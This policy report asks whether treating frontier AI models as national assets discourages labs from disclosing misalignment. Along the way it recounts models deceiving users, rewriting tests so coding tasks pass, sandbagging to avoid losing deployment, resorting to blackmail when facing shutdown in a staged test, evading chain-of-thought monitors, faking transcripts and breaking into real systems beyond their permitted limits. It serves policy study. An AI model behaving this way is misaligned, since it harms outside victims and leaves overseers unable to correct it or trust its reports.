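# Does treating frontier AI models as national assets discourage labs from disclosing misalignment?

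## Misalignment, and the ways a lab can disclose it

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes find that a model lies to its users, cheats on its tests or breaks into computers without permission. Governments have begun to treat the same models as strategic national assets to guard and use. Does that treatment make the companies less willing, or less free, to disclose what they find?

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They might withhold evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or uses means that its developer did not intend. Such evidence is a misalignment finding, whether it comes from a test, from training or from real use.

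### What counts as misalignment

Writers disagree about whose intentions count in deciding whether a model is misaligned. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes the intentions of whoever deploys the model, such as a government agency that runs it on its own network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, also includes those of users and society at large. For a question about disclosure, the developer's intentions matter most, because the developer knows what it meant the model to do and decides whether to admit that the model did something else.

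The word "misalignment" also covers problems that vary widely in seriousness. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies it even to a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic. Disclosure policies are needed for more serious cases, where a model exploits a loophole or conceals something because doing so advances an objective it has learned or been assigned. The most serious case would be a model with a lasting aim of undermining human control, but no study has shown that a deployed frontier model has one.

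Misalignment also differs from unreliability. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, distinguishes the two by what happens when the model improves. An unreliable model makes fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, while a misaligned one may get better at doing the wrong thing. Training can produce misalignment without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward each time a checker marks its attempt as a success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including shortcuts. In one experiment that CNAS describes, human judges watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping it, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

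Four forms of misalignment come up again and again in what labs publish.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". This definition is based on a model's outputs and their effects, so it can be applied without settling whether the model has a mind. According to CNAS, when OpenAI tested its 2025 model GPT-5 on conversations resembling real traffic, the model sometimes told users it had done things it had not done. Its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer, contradicted these claims.

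Cheating on tests is the most familiar form of reward hacking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, occasionally altered the tests for a coding task, even when told not to, so that it would appear to have succeeded.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, a model taking a chemistry test found a note warning that a high score would keep it from being deployed. According to CSIS, the model concluded in its reasoning that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

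A model can act outside its permitted limits without lying. In 2026 Anthropic ran a hacking exercise and wrongly told its model Claude Opus 4.7 that the exercise had no internet access. In four runs the model reached a real company's systems. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that they were real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of the four runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

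These forms often occur together. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogues cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of the 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent overstepped its task in some way and was deceptive about it.

### Why the lab usually holds the only evidence

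Anyone with an account can question a released model, and outside researchers have found faults that way. But they see only what the model gives its users. The lab has the training records, the transcripts of its internal tests and often the only full copy of the chain of thought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, but they never disclose much of this.

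Outsiders can't see even the outputs of models that a lab uses only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how labs use their models for AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. When a public product misbehaves, customers complain and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use gives outsiders no such signals. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), calls these unreleased systems America's greatest technological advantage and objects that their dangers are invisible to the public, policymakers and auditors. Its author wants labs to guard them better against theft and to report more about them to the government. Whether those two goals are compatible is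 a large part of this report's question.

Even the victims of a misaligned model may not notice it or know whose it is. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the Opus 4.7 case and two others in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. When it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did notice when OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July 2026, and it announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI investigated and traced the break-in to its own models.

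Outsiders learn about misalignment largely from what labs volunteer, as METR's catalogue of 44 cases shows. Twenty-one cases come from Anthropic's published model reports, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity. METR found the other 18 itself while testing models that companies had given it. METR warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Anthropic's large share is weak evidence about whose models behave worst, because a lab that publishes more will account for more of any such list.

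The lab's own evidence also has gaps. A model that underperforms on purpose spoils the test that should have exposed it, and models have become better at recognizing tests. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under evaluation over 80 percent of the time on some misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The records are sometimes unreliable too. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A lab may therefore be silent about a problem only because it has not seen it.

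### Who can receive a finding

Labs usually disclose misalignment publicly in a system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests and known failures. These cards can be frank about a model's problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card for GPT-6 Astra, rates the model as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. OpenAI runs programs that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write anything there that would reveal it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being detected.

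With that information, researchers can try to reproduce the result, customers can restrict what they let the model access, and legislators can ask questions. Publication is also the only route that reaches people the lab did not think to tell. But it reaches competitors and hackers as well, and Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could use published details of safeguards to get around them. System cards normally accompany a release, so a model that is never released may never have one, though Charnock and colleagues want labs to cover internal models too.

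Confidential reporting means sending a report to a government body or another restricted recipient that does not publish it. Rules in California, New York and the European Union already call for some reports of this kind. A government can assign specialists to the problem and, where the law allows, demand changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have given testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to unpublished versions of the filters that screen their models' traffic. The testers found ways round the filters, and the labs used the results to strengthen them. These weaknesses concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but they show what private access can achieve. However, the public cannot see whether officials acted on a confidential report.

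A government body can also publish its findings. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

Other labs can search their own records for the same fault, which neither officials nor the public can do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and within another day it had identified its three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).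 A private call from OpenAI might have prompted the same search at Anthropic, but not at a lab that nobody called.

The remaining recipient is an outside evaluator working under an agreement with the lab. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such agreement. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates were studied and could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the arrangement. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

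An evaluator in this position sees far more than the public does and can contradict the lab's account, but it also relies on the lab to invite it back. METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage labs from bringing in outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stand by their conclusions. METR has since asked for broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without that access, an evaluator can describe what the agents did but will struggle to establish why they did it.

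### Staged results, internal incidents and harm to outsiders

How much a finding proves, and how easily a lab could withhold it, depends on where it came from. Many of the best-known examples come from staged experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company, where a model could read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and that the model itself faced shutdown. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS acknowledges that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment. A staged result is evidence of what a model can do under pressure built into the experiment, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do in ordinary use, a caveat that Pistillo and colleagues also attach to their own examples.

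An incident inside the lab is different because nobody arranged it. During training runs in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. An internal team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. At that stage, no outsider had been harmed or had any reason to ask about the incident.

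About six weeks after the first sightings, agents using a rebuilt message board broke into Hugging Face, so the incident now harmed outsiders. An incident like this leaves traces on someone else's machines, and the injured party may go public or sue, so a lab that stays quiet risks someone else disclosing it first. Incidents that stay inside the lab are the most worrying, because they are better evidence than a staged result and there is no victim to report them.

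The lab also decides what to call a finding. Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had misled the models about where they were. That description fits the newest of the three models, which stopped once it concluded its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, even though in two of its four runs the model convinced itself that the real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic published the details, so readers can disagree with its judgment. If it had filed the cases internally as configuration errors, a search for misalignment findings would have missed them.

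### Suppression and displacement

Asset treatment, meaning any government practice of treating a model as strategic national property, could reduce disclosure in two ways. The lab might tell nobody outside (suppression), or it might tell the government instead of the public (displacement). Nothing is published in either case, so it may take a leak, a later admission or an official statement for outsiders to learn which happened.

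A lab's choice of whom to tell about misalignment greatly affects who can check the finding and act on it. If the lab suppresses the finding, any remedy depends on the lab alone. If it tells only the government, officials can still test the model and press for changes, but independent researchers cannot check the result, and other labs learn of it only if an official passes the warning on. Had OpenAI confined its July disclosure to a government office, Anthropic's review would have depended on whether that office told Anthropic.

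Many cases fall between full publication and silence. The two companies that shared their incidents with METR anonymously let the public learn what happened but not at which company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This deliberately keeps some information from the public, which seems reasonable as long as the summary discloses that the model misbehaved and roughly how. Displacement becomes worrying when the public no longer learns that there was a finding.

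Labs also had reasons to keep quiet before any government took an interest in their models. Charnock and colleagues mention the fear of exposing methods to competitors and of attracting public or regulatory scrutiny. An unpublished finding is therefore not by itself evidence against treating models as national assets. Measuring the effect of that treatment requires comparing what a lab discloses with what the same lab would have disclosed under the usual commercial pressures alone.

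## What it means to treat a model as a national asset

Treating an AI model as a national asset can mean six things, listed here from least to most state control: strategic rhetoric without action, state help with security, early government access, control over who may use the model, supply to the military, and a classified or state-owned programme. These affect a lab's freedom to speak in different ways, and that freedom does not always shrink at the same rate as state control grows. By late 2026, US policy had reached as far as supply to the military, and officials openly favoured the government owning shares in labs.

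### Rhetoric and help with security

President Donald Trump usually argues against regulating AI by saying that regulation would let China take the lead. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he and other officials kept making this argument even after a series of hacks by AI agents. Commentators use similar language. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says that advanced AI has crossed a threshold from commercial software to "strategic national assets". Such rhetoric does not legally limit what labs can publish, but it can reduce disclosure indirectly, because arguments against regulation also apply to laws that would require labs to report their failures.

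State help with security goes a little further. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists shared information, joint testing and technical support among the possible forms of help. A lab that accepts this help can still publish what its models do. But tighter security usually means that fewer employees can see sensitive results, so fewer can notice a problem or insist on publishing it.

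### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

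The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help officials choose those partners. The partners get access before the public does. A further clause states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

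Only part of this is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense (2026) that a lab can refuse to hand over its model but can't opt out of the NSA's judgment. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may never learn how its model scored.

The order also focuses on hacking and doesn't address whether a model lies to its users, cheats on tests or deliberately underperforms on them. Its threshold depends on hacking skill, so a deceptive model with modest skills would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes getting models to act on human values, to AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats. But the agency expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their training data and the results of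 red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Officials could therefore learn of a misalignment finding through a process designed for something else, without the public learning of it.

The order does not, on its face, stop a lab from publishing. But it makes government access subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", and it is unclear whom those terms bind. They are most naturally read as protecting the lab by keeping officials from leaking its trade secrets, but they would also fit an agreement under which the lab keeps quiet about what government testers found. Only the framework itself could settle whether the lab is bound too.

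### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement.

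Some of the framework's content leaked. People briefed on the meetings said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Open models, which anyone can download and test as often as they like, are exempt. This matters for disclosure because the framework covers only the models whose failures outsiders are least able to find themselves.

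In August, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework. It also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group objects to the executive branch choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

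Officials' first response came quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in its 132 pages beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused the narrower request on 30 October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

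The refusal came with an index that describes each of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. So officials were already approving partners for early access five weeks before the framework was final.

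The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations as reasons to keep the framework secret. It argues that the partner lists should also stay secret because they derive from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted for national security purposes. If a court accepts that argument, the government could also withhold other material that labs submit on similar terms, including misalignment findings. A lab could still publish its own copy unless the framework's terms forbid it.

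Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November, and no ruling or release had become public by early December 2026. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could end the kind of sharing that allowed Britain's AI Security Institute to report on Claude Mythos 5.

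### The export controls of June 2026

The US government's most forceful move to treat a model as a national asset came ten days after the executive order and did not depend on it. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend their software.

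Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic promptly.

Accounts differ on how the government learned of the weakness. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a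 report, and at least five other companies also called between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat.

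The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

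There were probably other causes besides the jailbreak. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The company later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

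Commerce let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Safety researchers use the word differently, and a model could be aligned in Lutnick's sense and still deceive its developers.

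The published evidence suggests the weakness was not very dangerous. Anthropic reran the test and found that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Officials have published no evidence of their own. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained more about Anthropic's attitude than about the weakness, and said there would have been no controls if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

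The controls restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from speaking publicly, although export law can also limit the publication of technical information. The same evening, the company published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the order and objected to it. Two and a half weeks later, it explained what Amazon had found. But the ban on foreign employees using the models could have hurt disclosure at an earlier stage, by preventing them from discovering misbehavior. Many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad.

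To end the dispute, Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will still publish its reports on hackers and other threats, but will give them to the government first. These promises concern people who misuse models and do not include a pledge to report misalignment.

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the change. Officials cleared the broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat that turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system in practice. One person familiar with the events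 told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House.

The June events are a warning to a lab that holds a misalignment finding. Amazon's discovery was about misuse and was arguably minor, yet Anthropic lost its best product within about a day of the discovery reaching the Treasury secretary. A lab might reasonably expect similar treatment for evidence that its model breaks into computers unprompted, whether it publishes that evidence or reports it privately.

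### Supply to the military, and state ownership

The US government is also a customer. Memorandum 11 directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A military contract can bring its own secrecy terms, but Anthropic's experience in early 2026 points to another pressure, the risk of losing government business. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted.

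That quarrel was about permitted uses, and Anthropic argued its side in public and in court. It still showed that a large customer can punish a supplier in ways an ordinary buyer can't, so a lab with defence revenue might hesitate to announce that the model it sold to the Pentagon sometimes ignores instructions. Yet the military has its own reasons to want to know. The same memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, steerable and controllable, and they can't do that if the lab hides evidence to the contrary. Supplying the military should therefore make private reports more likely, even if it makes public ones less likely.

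A classified or state-owned programme would restrict speech most. Its staff would need official permission to publish anything, and the state would decide whether anyone outside learned of a failure. American frontier labs remain private companies. But according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Trump and other officials have looked favourably on the government taking stakes in them, after it acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Part-ownership would give the government a financial as well as a strategic interest in a lab's reputation, though it would not by itself make the lab's work secret.

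In China, rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could sway opinion. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Yet Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. A state can therefore treat its labs as strategic and still let them release their models openly, which allows foreign researchers to look for deception in those models without the lab's cooperation.

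### The case for treating models as assets

The best-known argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI that far exceeds human abilities to bring a decisive military advantage, and argues that the labs' security is too weak to stop a state like China from stealing the models or the methods behind them. He therefore expects some form of government project, probably by 2027 or 2028. He also argues that protecting these secrets helps safety, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and fix a misaligned model, and leaks would put it in a close race.

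This is a serious argument for secrecy about how to build a model, but a much weaker one for secrecy about how a model fails. A rival that learns that an American model fakes its test results learns very little about training a better one, and may avoid the same mistake. Some findings reveal both, because explaining why a model misbehaved can mean describing how the lab trained it, but the lab can usually leave out the training details.

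Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a more limited conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want states to guard powerful models and advanced chips much as they guard nuclear material, so that terrorists can't get them. This position supports state help with security and some control over access. But they oppose a secret state crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

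Another, simpler argument is that a model that can break into banks and hospitals is dangerous whoever owns it, and that officials who see it early can patch the most important systems first. Even critics of the administration partly accept this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. On the night it lost Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. All of this requires secrecy about particular software flaws until someone has fixed them, and about methods that a thief could copy, but it doesn't require keeping misalignment findings from the public.

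### Securitisation

Critics worry that once officials describe a technology as a matter of national survival, secrecy will extend beyond what is justified. Security scholars call this process securitisation. In the definition RUSI uses, an issue is recast as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and decisions move from ordinary politics, where "debate, disclosure and oversight" are expected, to a small circle.

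Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the commentary, sees several signs of this. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart shifted its mandate towards national security. Even independent evaluators have begun to orient their work towards national security agencies. Evaluators whose methods and results depend on those agencies may have less freedom to publish misalignment findings.

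Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to how governments are providing it. The American order relies on a threshold that outsiders can't see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but it does so under a published law that anyone can read and challenge. Without common published standards, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and a company just labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse. Hurel calls this danger "capture", meaning that governments can shape what each company offers. Hurel proposes publishing the criteria for reviewing models and choosing trusted partners, even if some details stay secret.

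The critique shows convincingly that the government has hidden the terms on which it deals with labs, and this secrecy is well documented. It does not show that any lab has withheld a misalignment finding as a result, and the commentary is mainly about who gets to use a model. But the unpublished framework also matters for disclosure, because a lab that publishes nothing about a covered model might be keeping a promise to the government or protecting its own reputation, and outsiders can't tell which while the terms are secret.

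## How a lab decides whether to disclose

A lab that finds its model misbehaving weighs what it would gain by publishing against what it would lose. The claim that asset treatment discourages disclosure is a claim about that calculation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labs choose for themselves whether to publish much of what they learn about misalignment.
2. Asset treatment makes publishing more costly for them, or less rewarding.
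3. No legal duty to publish, and no other benefit of publishing, makes up the difference.
4. Labs therefore publish less than they would if governments treated their models as ordinary products.

Treating frontier models as national assets can discourage a lab from disclosing a finding only when the decision is close. In such cases, the lab would publish if the drawbacks were slightly smaller. A lab whose model has broken into another company's servers will probably disclose this whatever the government thinks, because the victim may do so first. Asset treatment also can't change the behaviour of a lab that would never publish an embarrassing result.

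The conclusion also applies only to publication. Whether a lab still tells the government about a finding depends on what the lab fears. If it fears that bad headlines will upset a defence customer, it can avoid them by reporting privately, so the government learns of the finding instead of the public. If it fears what officials themselves will do, a private report is as dangerous as a public one, and the lab has a reason to tell nobody. The June 2026 export controls, which followed a private report, gave labs that reason to tell nobody.

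### How much of disclosure is voluntary

The premise that labs can choose whether to disclose is the easiest to support. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, found that only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before releasing a model and reported the results on release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Companies would not differ this much if they were all under the same enforced duty to disclose. Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union limit labs' choice, but some of the required reports go only to officials.

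Labs also make promises about disclosure, but these leave them discretion over what to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to publish a model's relevant evaluations and its risk classification, "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. The company decides what counts as a hazard, so a lab that had made this kind of promise could withhold a finding for national security reasons without breaking it.

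A lab that brings in an independent evaluator may still be able to choose whether to disclose misalignment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what outside assessors might publish after working inside a lab, from nothing to detailed or continuous public reports. Under one option, they would announce only who they reviewed, why and when. The agreement could also let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review.

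Victims, leakers and government testers sometimes reveal a finding first, but for an incident that stays inside the company, the lab usually does decide.

### Why silence can backfire

One objection to the whole argument comes from economic theory, which predicts that under certain conditions a firm gains nothing by hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because buyers can check the product afterwards and enforce a guarantee.

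Suppose the product is a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the box holds the fewest apples consistent with the label, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

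Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom suggested that the same kind of game could describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator, which is closer to a frontier lab's position.

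Economists call this process unravelling. In a simple model, each lab's safety result has a score between 0 (very bad) and 1 (very good), with every score equally likely. Suppose only labs scoring above 0.5 publish. Outsiders will assume that silent labs score 0.25 on average, so any lab between 0.25 and 0.5 would look better if it published. Once those labs publish too, the average for silent labs drops to 0.125, which gives labs between 0.125 and 0.25 a reason to publish. If t is the score below which labs stay silent, a lab scoring exactly t must look equally good whether or not it publishes. Outsiders would judge it to be at t if it published and at the silent labs' average, t/2, if it didn't. These are equal only when t = 0, so every lab publishes.

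Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie. In the apple-box case, forbidding lies is enough. If labs were in the same position, governments wouldn't need to make them publish misalignment findings, because public suspicion of labs that stayed silent would push them to publish.

Labs are in a different position. Buyers can count apples, but they can't easily check a lab's statement that it searched its internal records and found no deception. A lab's assurance that its new model is well aligned is too vague to guarantee, much like Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to notice that the salesman has withheld something, but outsiders rarely know which tests a lab has run.

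The nine companies in the transparency index that didn't both test for risks and report the results kept offering models, although a sceptical market should have assumed that theirs were the most dangerous. Customers may not make that assumption, or they may make it and buy anyway. Either way, suspicion alone has not forced labs to publish, so the disadvantages of disclosing could still affect their decisions.

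### What publishing costs

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Smith explains in a set of Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that the cost can come from producing and verifying the information or from giving competitors something useful. With such a cost, a firm publishes only if its result beats what outsiders would assume about a silent firm by more than the cost.

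If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure lowers a lab's payoff by c, the cutoff t below which labs stay silent satisfies t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. A loss equal to 5 percent of the scale therefore keeps the worst 10 percent of results out of public view, and a loss of 10 percent hides the worst 20 percent. Once the loss reaches half the scale, no lab publishes. Outsiders understand this and think less of silent labs, but that penalty is no longer large enough to make the labs with the worst results disclose them.

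This model gives the argument its simplest support, because any added burden on disclosure leads a lab to withhold some results, starting with the worst. The burden need not come from the government. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies often publish tests of what their models can do because good scores help sales, whereas reporting risks could expose them to liability and lawsuits. Treating models as national assets adds to that burden if a finding might also bring an emergency order, lose the lab a government contract, or require weeks of legal review.

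Smith mentions the common criticism that Verrecchia's model assumes the same disclosure cost whatever the firm reveals. For labs, the cost probably depends on the finding. Evidence that a model breaks into computers unprompted is more likely to alarm officials than evidence that it flatters its users. A lab could therefore keep publishing long system cards full of minor faults while withholding the few findings that matter most for security. Anyone who measured disclosure by counting pages or findings would miss the change.

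The cost of disclosure can also fall over time. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a slide summary of the paper, that the cutoff falls with the cost, which could explain why firms sometimes release bad accounting news late. A lab might also publish a misalignment finding months later, once it has fixed the fault and officials have lost interest. Late publication is better than none, but other labs could be running models with the same fault in the meantime.

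### Gag rules and excusable silence

Managers sometimes withhold news even when revealing it would cost the firm nothing. Dye (1985) tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, using forecasts of a firm's annual earnings as an example. In Dye's best-known explanation, outsiders don't know whether a manager has any news. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to report, so outsiders can't take silence as proof of bad news, and managers who do have bad news can keep quiet without being identified.

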